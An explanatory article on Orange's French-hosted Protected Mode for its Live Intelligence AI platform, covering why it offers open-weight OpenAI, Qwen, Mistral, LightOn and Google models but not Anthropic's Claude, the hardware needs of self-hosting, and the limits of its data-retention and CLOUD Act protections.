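# Orange's Protected Mode: why it runs OpenAI and Qwen models but not Anthropic's, and how to judge what it protects

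## What Orange launched and which models it offers

On 17 November 2026 the French telecoms company Orange launched Protected Mode, a setting in Live Intelligence, its platform for selling AI tools to other organisations. When an employee uses it, the AI models and the organisation's data and documents stay in France, in an environment that Orange runs itself. The models on offer include some from OpenAI and from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, but none from Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, according to *Orange’s Protected Mode runs OpenAI and Qwen models, not Anthropic’s* (Constantin, 2026), published on the technology news site The Next Web on 24 November.

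Protected Mode, the French environment on Orange's Live Intelligence platform, offers OpenAI and Qwen models, along with models from Google and two French companies, Mistral and LightOn. It doesn't include Anthropic's Claude models, but Orange still offers those in Open Mode, the platform's other setting, where companies outside Orange host the models in Europe or Switzerland.

An Orange Business spokesperson gave The Next Web the lists of models in each mode and said Orange updates them regularly. The lists date from late November 2026 and name the developers but not the model versions. More sources report the launch date, the French hosting and Orange's role as operator, but they all rely on one company announcement. Orange Business (2026) announced on 17 November that Protected Mode was available to all customers that day. ABC Bourse's *Orange met en avant une IA « de confiance »* (2026)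 repeats the company's description of an environment in France, operated by Orange, for work that needs more control over data processing. Salerno (2026), in *Orange, AI protetta e nuove reti per le imprese*, gave Italian readers the same details a day later. The announcement is good evidence of what Orange is selling, but weaker evidence of how the service behaves once a customer switches it on.

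### Where Live Intelligence came from

Orange Business is the division of the Orange group that sells networks, cloud services and cybersecurity to other organisations. In November 2024, when it launched the multi-model version of Live Intelligence, it said it had 30,000 employees in 65 countries and more than 30,000 business customers.

Orange's first AI service of this kind was eight months older. On 19 March 2024, Orange Business (2024) announced two generative AI offers for French customers in partnership with LightOn, then a start-up. One provided computing infrastructure and the other a finished application. Orange Business hosted both in its own data centres in France, on its Cloud Avenue platform, with hardware from Hewlett Packard Enterprise. LightOn supplied the language models and the user interface, according to Mobile Europe's *Orange Business launches managed GenAI for businesses*.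 LightOn (2024) presented Orange Business as the first company in France to offer a trusted service covering the whole life of a generative AI project. The arrangement at the centre of Protected Mode, a model on Orange's own machines in France, therefore dates from March 2024, as does LightOn's part in it.

The menu of models began separately, on an internal platform for Orange's employees. According to Fierce Network's *Orange creates internal AI cloud for employees, sells to businesses, too*, the company built the platform so that staff could choose among several AI models and not become too dependent on any one. The options included OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, LightOn's Paradigm and models from Mistral.

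More than 50,000 Orange employees had tried Live Intelligence in the year before Orange Business put it on sale to companies of all sizes and to local authorities. Much of the sales pitch was about "shadow AI", which is when employees paste company information into free online tools that their employer neither chose nor monitors. Live Intelligence gave employees an approved alternative, with ready-made prompts for jobs such as summarising a document or writing up a meeting, and gave managers a dashboard of which models people used and how much. Orange promised that customers' data would stay in Europe, a looser promise on location than the one in March. Mobile Europe reported alongside the launch that OpenAI had agreed to give Orange direct access to its models, with processing and hosting in European data centres.

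Sources differ slightly on the launch date. A release on AETOSWire about the platform's expansion to the Gulf puts the French launch in September 2024. The dates may differ because the November announcement describes an addition to an existing Live Intelligence range. The Gulf version is also hosted locally, on infrastructure that Edarat Group, a regional cloud company, supplies from Saudi Arabia.

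The platform now does more than answer questions. Orange Business divides it into a Portal for ordinary staff, a Studio for development teams and a Console where IT departments supervise access and use. Orange Business built Studio with LangChain, an American company that makes software for building AI agents. It markets Studio to organisations that want to move from AI assistants to agents that act with some autonomy.

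Constantin reports that Live Intelligence as a whole has more than 150 customers, all outside Orange. That is equivalent to roughly one in 200 of the 30,000 business customers of 2024. The figure counts organisations, not individual users. Protected Mode was a week old when Constantin's report came out, and nobody has published a count of the customers who have turned it on.

### From one French-hosted model to several

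Before Protected Mode, customers who wanted French hosting had to give up their choice of models. An earlier Orange Business product description lists two forms of Live Intelligence. One offered several models and ran on European infrastructure. Orange operated the other, which it labelled "sovereign", in France on Cloud Avenue, with a single language model, Alfred, a derivative of Meta's Llama 3. Customers of the sovereign form could load their own documents and search them with Alfred's help.

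Protected Mode keeps the country, cloud platform and operator of that sovereign form, but replaces its single model with a choice of models from five developers. It is part of the same platform as Open Mode, so an organisation can have both without buying two products. Judging from the two descriptions, Protected Mode appears to be the sovereign form's successor. Anne-Marie Thiollet, chief product and marketing officer at Orange Business, said in The Next Web that businesses "no longer want to choose" between AI's power and the protection of their data. Most of the models on offer now spare them that choice, but customers who want Anthropic's models still have to make it.

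The table compares the two modes as they stood on 24 November 2026. Most of it comes from Constantin, and Raby (2026), in *Orange lance un mode hébergé en France pour son IA d'entreprise*, added that the separation between the modes extends to connectors, the links between the platform and a company's other software.

| | Protected Mode | Open Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Developers in the line-up | Mistral, LightOn, Alibaba (Qwen), Google, OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Mistral |
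| Place of hosting | France | Europe or Switzerland |
| Operator of the hosting | Orange, across its data centres and Cloud Avenue | Companies outside Orange |
| Conversations, agents and connectors | Separate from those in Open Mode | Separate from those in Protected Mode |
| Who has access | Employees whom the customer selects | Employees whom the customer selects |

Orange describes Open Mode as the wider choice, but lists four developers for it and five for Protected Mode. The wider choice must therefore come from more models per developer. On these lists, Anthropic appears only in Open Mode, and LightOn and Qwen appear only in Protected Mode, so an employee with access to Open Mode alone could use Anthropic's models but not those from LightOn or Qwen.

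OpenAI, Google and Mistral appear in both columns, but the version names are missing, and developers sell models of very different size and ability under one brand. If an employee got a good result from a Google model in Open Mode, the Google model in Protected Mode may not be the same one. To compare the modes, a customer needs the exact name and version of each model from Orange.

Customers choose from a catalogue of models that Orange selects. In an interview for Belgian customers, an Orange Business expert said the company may leave out language models it doesn't consider safe or ethical. That policy can hardly explain why Protected Mode excludes Anthropic's models, since Orange offers Anthropic models one click away, outside that mode.

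A user with access to both modes can switch between them with a click on the screen, and the customer pays no extra fee for turning Protected Mode on. Conversations and agents from one mode do not carry over to the other. Orange says that in either mode it keeps no customer data and trains no models on it, a commitment it calls Zero Data Retention. Protected Mode is hosted in France, but it does not yet hold SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's qualification for trusted cloud services and the strictest official standard.

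### One request, from the screen to the answer

An example makes the differences in the table easier to judge. Suppose an employee in a purchasing department has a forty-page supplier contract and wants to know how her company can get out of it. She opens the Portal, selects Protected Mode, picks a model from the list, uploads the contract and types her question. Platforms of this type generally handle such a request as follows.

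The model the employee has picked is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes which text is likely to come next. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine the result. The developer sets them through training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts them over an enormous body of text until the predictions become good. After training, the weights stay fixed. Answering the employee's question doesn't change them, so the model does not learn her contract unless someone later uses the contract in a new round of training.

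Answering the question may not require all forty pages, so the platform can search the contract for passages about termination and place them before the question. Orange's description of the platform includes this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation. The platform then sends the combined text to a server that holds the model's weights.

The server then runs the trained model to produce an answer, a step called inference. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the model's weights and the tokens to compute a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process with the longer text. A one-page answer takes several hundred rounds. The words appear on the employee's screen as the server produces them, and she might read that the contract requires six months' written notice.

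The hosting rows of the table describe that server. In Protected Mode, it is in France, in the environment that Orange runs. In Open Mode, the question and the contract passages go to a host outside Orange. Ordinarily, a server can only process text it can read, so it matters who operates the server, even if they delete everything a moment later.

An agent repeats this computation many times and takes actions in between. Raby's example is sorting internal requests. A company might have an agent read each message that arrives in a shared mailbox, use the model to decide whether it concerns payroll, equipment or leave, and open a ticket for the right team. Ordinary software carries out the model's decisions. The agent needs a connector to the mailbox and another to the ticketing system. A connector may let the platform only read from another system, or may also let it make changes there. An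 agent that can make changes can do damage that a wrong answer on a screen cannot. Because the two modes have separate connectors, a company should expect to set up and approve them for each mode.

Orange can run a model on its own machines only if it has the model's weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download under a licence that sets out what others may do with them. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model without sending requests to the developer. The developer of a closed model does not publish the weights, and customers normally reach the model through the developer's own service or an authorised cloud company. A developer can also share weights under a private agreement, so the public can't necessarily download every model Orange runs on its own machines.

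OpenAI and Google each have both open-weight and closed models, which is another reason not to assume that "OpenAI" in the Protected Mode column means the model behind ChatGPT. Claude is a closed model, which is the most likely reason Orange offers it only in the mode where another company does the hosting.

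## Why Anthropic's models are not on the list

Orange has not said why Protected Mode leaves out Claude. The most likely reason is that Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model, while all five developers whose models are in Protected Mode have published the weights of at least one model.

This explanation is incomplete, though, because a developer can license a closed model to run on a customer's premises and still keep the weights private. Google does this with Gemini, and Anthropic began doing it with Claude two weeks after Orange launched Protected Mode. Orange could run Claude itself only if Anthropic offered it a way to do so, and in November 2026 Anthropic apparently did not.

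### How a company runs another developer's model

A company that wants to host someone else's model first needs the weights, which come as very large files. OpenAI put the files for its two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and anyone can download them.

The licence determines what the company may do with the files it downloads. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and resell the material without paying a fee, as long as they pass on the licence text and notices. The permission has no end date and OpenAI can't revoke it. Other licences are much narrower. For example, Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 2 in 2024 for research use only, and a business that wanted to sell a service built on the model had to buy a separate licence. Orange resells access to the models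 it runs, so it needs commercial rights as well as the files.

Next, the company copies the weights into the memory of its own chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), which can do many of a language model's multiplications at once. Free programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp load the weights and run the model. OpenAI worked with both projects before it released gpt-oss, according to its *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), so a company with suitable chips didn't have to write that software itself.

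The last step is to serve requests. The program receives text from the company's own applications, runs the model on it and sends back the answer. It works on several requests at once, so many people can share one copy of the model. When demand exceeds what the chips can handle, the company buys more chips and loads a second copy.

None of this needs a connection to the developer. The weights, the program and the employee's text are all on the host's machines, and the computation uses nothing else. If the purchasing employee with the supplier contract picks an open-weight OpenAI model that Orange hosts, OpenAI doesn't receive the contract, doesn't know that she asked and can't charge for the answer. It can't switch the model off either. If OpenAI closed tomorrow, the files on Orange's disks would work as before. (An agent with a web search tool does of course send something out, but the tool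 makes that connection, and the host decides whether to allow it.)

### How many chips a model needs

Whether a company can run a model also depends on the total size of its weights. That size in bytes is the number of weights, also called parameters, times the number of bits per weight, divided by eight.

The larger OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, and at that size the model would take up

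117 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 234 gigabytes.

A common type of data-centre GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights would fill three of them almost completely. OpenAI released the model in a more compact format, MXFP4. It stores each parameter in 4 bits and gives every block of 32 parameters a shared 8-bit scaling factor, which adds a quarter of a bit per parameter. The total falls to

117 billion × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 62 gigabytes.

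That fits on one 80-gigabyte chip and leaves about 18 gigabytes for the intermediate results the server must keep for each conversation. The true figure differs a little because OpenAI left a small share of the parameters in a larger format. The same calculation for gpt-oss-20b, which has 21 billion parameters, gives about 11 gigabytes, and OpenAI says 16 gigabytes of memory are enough to run it.

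Both models use a design called mixture of experts, which reduces the computation needed for each token but not the memory. Each layer of gpt-oss-120b contains 128 sub-networks, called experts, and the model uses only four of them for any one token. It therefore computes with about 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters at a time, which makes it fast. But the next token may need different experts, so all 117 billion parameters have to be in memory.

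Larger models need several chips. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, so the weights alone need seven 80-gigabyte chips. Manufacturers commonly sell servers with eight such chips, so even a model of this size can fit in one machine, though serving thousands of employees would take many copies of it.

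Anthropic does not disclose how large its Claude models are, but these calculations make it unlikely that hardware keeps Claude out of Protected Mode. Orange has data centres and can buy more servers, but it can't run Claude on them without the model's weights, which Anthropic won't provide.

### What the five developers publish

Every developer in the Protected Mode line-up has models that Orange could have obtained without the developer's secret files. The table gives examples, but Orange may run different models, since it has not published their names and versions.

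| Developer | Examples of open-weight models | Licence of those examples | Examples of closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | Apache 2.0 | GPT-6 |
| Google | Gemma 3 | Google's own terms, with a list of prohibited uses | Gemini |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | Qwen3-Max |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 3 | Apache 2.0 | Mistral Medium 3 |
| LightOn | Alfred (2023 version) | Apache 2.0 | None needed for this comparison: LightOn supplies Orange directly |

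Four of the five keep some of their models closed, often the ones they charge most for, and they change licences from one release to the next. A customer who sees only "Qwen" or "Mistral" on a menu therefore can't tell which terms apply. Mistral Large 4 is open-weight, according to Telecompaper's *Orange Cyberdefense to detect security vulnerabilities with Mistral's latest AI model*, and Orange's cybersecurity arm has early access to a variant built for security work. That makes Large 4 a plausible candidate for Protected Mode, but Orange hasn't confirmed it.

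LightOn is a special case because it has supplied Orange directly since March 2024. Such a private agreement gives Orange the weights whether or not the public can download them. Anthropic could in principle sign a similar agreement.

### How OpenAI's models reached Orange's data centres

OpenAI's place on the list looks odd at first because its best-known models are as closed as Anthropic's. Under a 2024 agreement with OpenAI, Orange could use the models but did not have its own copies.

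That changed on 5 August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI had postponed the release in July over security concerns. Orange (2025) announced the same day that it would deploy both models on its own infrastructure, from its large data centres in France to small servers on a customer's site. Orange had early access to the models, and OpenAI named it, AI Sweden and the American data company Snowflake as partners that had helped OpenAI learn how organisations would use them.

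Orange wanted to use the models to diagnose network faults without sending network data outside the company, and to train them on African languages for its customers in Africa. It also planned to distil them, training smaller models to imitate them on narrow tasks. It intended to build on Live Intelligence as well, a plan that led to Protected Mode fifteen months later.

The licence was the same for everyone, though the announcement reads like an exclusive deal. Any French competitor could have downloaded the same files that afternoon. Early access gave Orange a head start and some contact with OpenAI's engineers. Orange didn't need OpenAI's permission to keep running the models afterwards.

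Orange has not confirmed that these are the OpenAI models in Protected Mode today, but it is fairly safe to infer that they are. They are the OpenAI models that Orange has said it would run in its own data centres, and OpenAI does not seem to have released a newer general-purpose model in the series. OpenAI's list of releases from late September to early November 2026 includes several versions of GPT-6 and an image model, but OpenAI describes none of them as open-weight. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* reported speed tests of a chip the company had designed, and the open model used in those tests was still gpt-oss-120b.

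The "OpenAI" entry in Protected Mode therefore most likely means a model from August 2025, while ChatGPT moved to GPT-6 in October 2026. The two differ in kind as well as age. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on text only, most of it English, so the models can't read a photograph or a scanned drawing. At the release OpenAI itself recommended its closed models to developers who wanted images, built-in tools or close integration with its platform. It compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models of the time. (How much that gap matters for office work is a question for the comparison of models on quality and cost.)

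Anthropic has no equivalent of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released while withholding the weights of its best models. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, argued before the release that OpenAI had built gpt-oss only from techniques that were already public. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reported his view that this let the company release something useful without exposing the methods behind its commercial models. On that reading, gpt-oss is a separate product that OpenAI designed to be given away.

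### How Anthropic distributes Claude

Anthropic sells Claude through its own service and through the big cloud companies. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* advertises availability on all the major cloud platforms and a choice of region for storing data and running inference. Whichever service or region customers choose, they send their text to a machine that Anthropic or a cloud company controls, and the model's weights stay there.

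The terms for using Claude in Europe differ from cloud to cloud. In July 2026, InfoQ (2026) reported that Claude had become available on Microsoft's cloud, but that European customers could not keep all processing within the EU because Microsoft's only regional data zone for Claude was in the United States. Anthropic also remained an independent processor of the prompts and answers, and its safety staff could review text that automatic filters had flagged. Orange must be using another route for Open Mode, which is hosted in Europe or Switzerland, but it has not named the host.

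Anthropic's reluctance to publish weights is a matter of policy. In July 2026 many American technology companies, including Google and OpenAI, signed an open letter, led by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, that urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic was the only leading AI lab that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website that it had never asked for a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He worried about the most capable ones, because a developer can't take back weights once it has released them, and can hardly monitor how people use them or enforce safeguards. He wanted all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to be tested for safety before release.

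Anthropic may also have a commercial reason to keep its weights closed. Axios pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still depend on selling access to closed models, so releasing their best weights would mean giving away their main product. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, have said scrutiny of open models could lead to rules that protect the largest companies. Amodei's safety argument doesn't explain why Anthropic hasn't released even a small, harmless model of the kind he praises, though a company of its size may simply not want to maintain a second product line. Whatever the motive, Orange has no Anthropic weights to download.

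### What Orange has said about its rule

The best evidence that Anthropic's models are absent because their weights aren't available comes from Orange, though not from its account of Protected Mode. In July 2026 Vincent Garnier, head of data and AI at Orange Business, told Fierce Network that business customers who want a sovereign option on Live Intelligence have to select an open-source model that Orange has already secured. By "open-source" he presumably meant open-weight, as people in the industry often do.

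Four months later Orange launched Protected Mode, its sovereign option. Anthropic was the only developer missing from it, and the only one with no open models. That is the list we would expect if Protected Mode can run only open models. We would also expect OpenAI and Google to appear with different models from the ones they offer in Open Mode.

However, Garnier was describing the platform in general, and he didn't connect the rule with Anthropic. Price can't explain why Claude is available in one mode and not in the other, although Garnier called Claude very expensive and Orange asks its own employees for a compelling reason before they use it. The explanation has to involve who hosts the model and where, because that is what differs between the modes. A failed negotiation between Orange and Anthropic would also fit these facts, but neither company has mentioned one.

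### Closed models on a customer's premises

Garnier's rule may be Orange's choice rather than a technical necessity, because closed models can run outside their developer's data centres. Google has the longest record of this, with Google Distributed Cloud, hardware and software that Google or a partner installs at the customer's site. Vithal Shirodkar, who runs the product, announced that it would include Gemini, with a public preview from the third quarter of 2025 on systems with Nvidia's chips. The customer can use Gemini there but doesn't get a file it can copy to another machine.

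One version is air-gapped, meaning it runs with no connection to outside networks, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*. So a closed model can be as cut off from its developer as an open one, at least while it runs. Unlike with an open model, though, Google still decides by contract who may have the system and on what terms.

Google has since made Gemini generally available in this form. Early users running it on their own premises included several Singaporean government agencies and KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. Cirrascale, an American company that rents out computing power for AI, sells its own customers access to Gemini on such a system, according to StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud*. This is close to what Orange does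 with Live Intelligence.

This leaves it unclear which Google model Protected Mode runs. It could be Gemma, Google's open-weight family, or Gemini under a licence of this type. Gemma is more likely, because it fits Garnier's rule and because neither company has announced that Orange installed Google Distributed Cloud for this purpose, which both would have had good reason to advertise. A customer can find out by asking Orange for the model's name. If it is Gemma, the whole list fits the open-weight rule. If it is Gemini, Orange has already made an exception for one closed model, and Claude's absence must be due to what Anthropic was willing to offer.

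On launch day Anthropic had nothing comparable on the market, though five days earlier, on 12 November 2026, it had opened a test version of a product that sounds similar. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) invited companies to run Claude agents in their own environment. Companies could run the software around the model, such as the servers, databases and tools that an agent uses. Requests to the model itself still went to Anthropic or another provider, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Private Beta for Company-Run Claude Agent Infrastructure* (2026). An agent that sorts a company's mail would therefore keep its tools in the company's environment but send the text of the mail to an outside provider.

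Claude became available on customers' premises at the start of December. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announced that companies could run it in their own data centres through AWS AI Factories, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. The customer provides space, electricity and cooling, and AWS installs and operates the chips, networks and storage. Staff use Claude through Bedrock, the AWS service that also offers it in the public cloud, but inference takes place inside the building. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that customers can choose Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, while the more advanced Fable is available only in some regions.

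Amazon says that Nitro v7, its new hardware for isolating workloads, keeps both AWS and Anthropic from seeing the customer's data. It also says the hardware was one reason Anthropic agreed to on-premises use for the first time (Сизов, 2026, *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*). Amazon doesn't say so explicitly, but hardware that keeps an operator from seeing the data could presumably also keep a customer from accessing the model's weights, which would suit a developer that doesn't want them to leak.

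If Orange put an AI Factory in one of its French data centres to run Claude, the location would suit Protected Mode, but AWS would run the system, and Orange defines the mode as an environment that Orange runs itself. *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists other open points. Neither AWS nor Anthropic describes operation without a network connection or has said that customers may own the weights or take them elsewhere. AWS doesn't publish prices. Each installation serves one customer or a group that the customer designates, such as several agencies of one government, and it is unclear whether more than 150 unrelated companies on Live Intelligence would count as such a group. Amazon named a Turkish bank, a Brazilian legal technology company and the oil company Petrobras as interested customers, but nobody in the EU.

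Researchers at Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, found the same pattern across the market for "sovereign" AI. Offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI give buyers more control over where computing happens and who handles the data, but they often change how buyers depend on those companies without ending the dependence. Cornelißen applies this distinction to Claude. An AI Factory does much more to keep a company's data from the provider, but it doesn't ensure that the company could carry on if the provider stopped supplying the model, or had to stop, as Anthropic briefly had to with two models in June 2026.

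OpenAI's closed models are also coming to AI Factories, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). Orange therefore faces the same decision about both companies. It can continue to offer only models whose weights it holds, which include an OpenAI model from 2025 but no Claude. Or it can let an American cloud company operate part of Protected Mode to get newer models from both, but it would then have to qualify its claim that it runs the environment.

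## How far French hosting protects a customer's data

Hosting in France mainly protects a customer's data from companies other than Orange. When Orange runs a model on its own machines, neither the model's developer nor an American cloud company needs to receive the customer's questions and documents. But the location doesn't determine what Orange stores, or whether a foreign court could order Orange to hand it over.

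A customer can judge how well its data is protected by asking where the processing takes place, who operates the machines, whose courts can compel that operator, and who has verified the answers. It should ask in that order, because the relevant courts depend on who the operator is, and any answer that hasn't been verified has to be taken on trust. The table gives short answers as of late November 2026.

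| Question | Protected Mode | Open Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the processing take place? | France | Europe or Switzerland |
| Who operates the machines? | Orange | Companies outside Orange, probably including Google |
| Whose courts can compel the operator? | French courts, and possibly American ones because Orange does business in the US | European courts, and American ones where the host is American |
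| Who has verified the answers? | Mainly Orange's own security company; no SecNumCloud qualification | Mainly Orange's own security company |

Much of the detail comes from contract documents that Orange wrote before launching Protected Mode. They are good evidence of how the company ran Live Intelligence until then, but Orange may have changed some of the terms since.

### Where the processing takes place

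Orange says it hosts Protected Mode in France. It made the same promise about the earlier sovereign version in Orange Business' *General and Specific Terms of Use (GSTU) Live Intelligence Sovereign Space* (2025).

The hosting country for models outside that French environment varies by model. Orange Business' *Appendix to the Service Description* (2026) listed the locations as of 6 February 2026. Claude ran in Belgium, Google's Gemini models in Belgium and the Netherlands, and OpenAI's models in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) or Switzerland. Three models from Mistral, a French company, were due that month and would run in the Netherlands.

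Hosting data in France protects it only partly, because people in other countries can still read it remotely. Orange Business' *Service Description for Live Intelligence* (March 2026), which sets out the contract terms, lists the companies that may process customers' personal data on Orange's behalf. One is an Orange affiliate in Mauritius that provides customer support, and the data it processes is listed as "All". Orange covers this with the EU's standard contractual clauses, a template contract for sending personal data outside the EU.

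The March terms cover both the main platform and the sovereign form, and the list of companies has no exception for the sovereign form. If Orange kept the same support arrangement for Protected Mode, someone in Mauritius might be able to open a document stored only in France. A customer that chose the mode to keep its data in France should ask Orange whether support staff abroad can see conversations and files, and who approves their access.

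### Who operates the machines

A server in France can belong to an American company. An older set of user terms for the main platform, Orange Business' *General and Specific Terms of Use (GSTU) Live Intelligence*, listed Paris as the place where Gemini models ran, on machines in Google's Paris cloud region. A customer who asked only about location would have been told Paris, but Google would still have processed its text.

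Orange runs Protected Mode itself. Google Cloud appears to host Open Mode, since Orange Business stated in its March terms that Google Cloud hosted the whole service except the sovereign form. Google's Irish subsidiary provided the platform and some of the models, and could process all the data. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary received only the extracts it needed to answer a request.

In February, Orange gave Claude's location as "Europe-west1", Google Cloud's name for its Belgian region, so Google probably hosted Claude for Orange at the time. Orange hasn't said whether Open Mode works the same way, but its description of that mode is consistent with that.

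The Belgian product page, Orange Business' *Live Intelligence*, advertises "Hosting in Orange Business Data Centers in Europe", but the March contract contradicts that for everything except the sovereign form. Where the two differ, a customer should go by the contract and its list of sub-processors (the companies that handle personal data for Orange).

### What Zero Data Retention covers

In Zero Data Retention, the promise about training is firmer than the promise to keep no data. A clause in the March contract rules out training the AI models on the text users provide or the answers they receive.

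"Keeps no data" can't be literally true of the whole platform. Orange Business' main product page, *Live Intelligence*, listed conversation history and document upload among the features in late November 2026. The platform has to store a conversation to show it to an employee the next day. If she can ask about an uploaded contract a week later, the platform has also kept the file, and usually an index for searching it.

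Older documents give the retention periods. Under Orange Business' *Privacy Notice on the Protection of Personal Data*, the platform kept questions for six months and the organisation's documents for as long as the service lasted. The March contract also set a six-month maximum for keeping data that the service generates. In the sovereign form, the customer's data protection officer could read the history of questions and answers, which means the history existed in France too.

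The privacy notice also shows that Orange used some of this text for its own purposes. European data protection law distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, from the processor, which follows the controller's instructions. For most purposes, the customer was the controller and Orange the processor. But Orange made itself the controller for usage statistics and the detection of misuse. The data for both included the text of questions and answers, which Orange kept for six months. Neither purpose is training, so the notice doesn't contradict the promise about training, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing is kept.

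Zero retention here probably has the narrower meaning common in the industry. The server that runs the model discards each request after answering it, while the application around the model still stores conversations and files. Slack's *Data retention policy* lists Front, an email tool, as applying zero retention to every request it sends to OpenAI and Mistral while storing its own data in encrypted form elsewhere. LiveKit, which makes software for voice agents, says that zero retention "is not a certification or a standard test" and that features that depend on stored data still keep it.

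On that reading, the model server discards the passages from the supplier contract within moments, but the platform keeps the contract and the conversation. Only Orange's current terms would show whether it tightened its practice in November. A customer should ask how long Orange stores each kind of data, whether deletion also reaches backups, and whether Orange still reads questions and answers to compile statistics and detect misuse.

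The difference matters legally because nobody can hand over text that no longer exists. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve chat records it would otherwise have deleted, as part of a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements, because it had no records of theirs to preserve. A six-month history stored on Orange's platform does not have this protection.

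Until recently, the user terms of both the main platform and the sovereign form forbade employees to enter banking data or the sensitive categories in Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which include health, religion, political opinions and trade union membership. Hosting in France did not lift the ban. A personnel department planning to upload sick notes to Protected Mode should first check whether the ban still applies.

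### Whose courts can compel the operator

Any court can issue an order to a company within its jurisdiction, so French courts can compel Orange. European customers worry most about the American CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018 while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to give investigators emails it stored in Ireland.

The Act settled that question by amending an older law on stored communications. A provider must disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. An order therefore applies only if the company falls under American jurisdiction, has possession, custody or control of the data, and provides an electronic communication service or a remote computing service, which means storing or processing data for the public. A platform like Live Intelligence would probably count. If the conditions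 are met, the company cannot refuse merely because the server is in France.

Even under the Act, American investigators generally need a warrant from a judge to get the content of communications stored on European servers. The judge must find probable cause that the data contain evidence of a crime.

A company possesses data that it holds, and has custody of data that it looks after for someone else. Control is harder to define, and American courts have used two tests for it in disputes over evidence. Under one, a company controls data that it has a legal right to obtain. Under the other, it controls data that it can obtain in practice, so having an administrator's password might be enough.

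European law can conflict with a foreign order to hand over data. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court order alone is not a sufficient ground for transferring personal data. The transfer also needs an international agreement or some other ground in the regulation. A French law of 1968, often called the blocking statute, also restricts handing over business information for use in foreign proceedings. A company subject to both legal systems may have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

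### An American host, a French host and a downloaded model

The clearest case is an American company that hosts data in Europe, as Google apparently does for Open Mode. Lawyers broadly agree that the Act can reach that data, because the American parent normally controls what its European subsidiaries hold. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's agreement. He said he couldn't, and added that this had never happened.

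American cloud companies reply that they challenge orders they consider unlawful and let customers encrypt data with their own keys. Encryption protects archived data well but is weaker protection for AI, because the server ordinarily needs readable text to produce an answer. To address this, the AWS service that lets companies run Claude on their own premises uses hardware that AWS says prevents it from seeing the customer's data. If the hardware works as described, AWS could argue that it does not control the text even though it operates the machines.

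Orange in Protected Mode is a different case because it is a French company that holds data in France but also does business in the United States. Legal opinion is divided on whether US law reaches such companies. The US Department of Justice said in a 2019 paper on the Act that a foreign company's exposure depends on the nature, quantity and quality of its contacts with the United States. On that view, a permanent American business could be enough to expose a company, though a few American customers might not be. A University of Cologne legal opinion, commissioned by the German interior ministry and made public in December 2025, took a broad view, concluding that even purely European companies could come within reach if they had relevant business in the US.

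Orange Business sells to companies in the United States, so its customers have reason to ask whether an American court could obtain their data. A court could direct an order at Orange's American subsidiary. The subsidiary could reply that it has neither the right nor the means to fetch conversations from its parent's servers in France, which is a strong argument if Orange has separated the systems. That argument would fail if the court claimed jurisdiction over the French parent, because the parent possesses the data. Orange would then have to rely on its limited contacts with the United States and on French law.

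A Canadian case shows that the risk extends beyond the United States. In September 2025 an Ontario judge refused to cancel an order requiring the French cloud company OVHcloud to give the police customer data held on servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud had objected that French law forbade it to comply. Orange Business works in 65 countries, and courts in many of them could try to compel it to hand over data in the same way.

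Nobody can therefore promise complete immunity to a company with business abroad. An interviewee in a study by EGE, a Paris school of economic warfare, said it is extremely hard to be fully sure that the CLOUD Act won't apply, because American judges apply it. Still, the exposure looks much smaller in Protected Mode than in Open Mode. An American prosecutor can rely on settled law to get data from Google, but would have to win at least one contested argument to get it from Orange.

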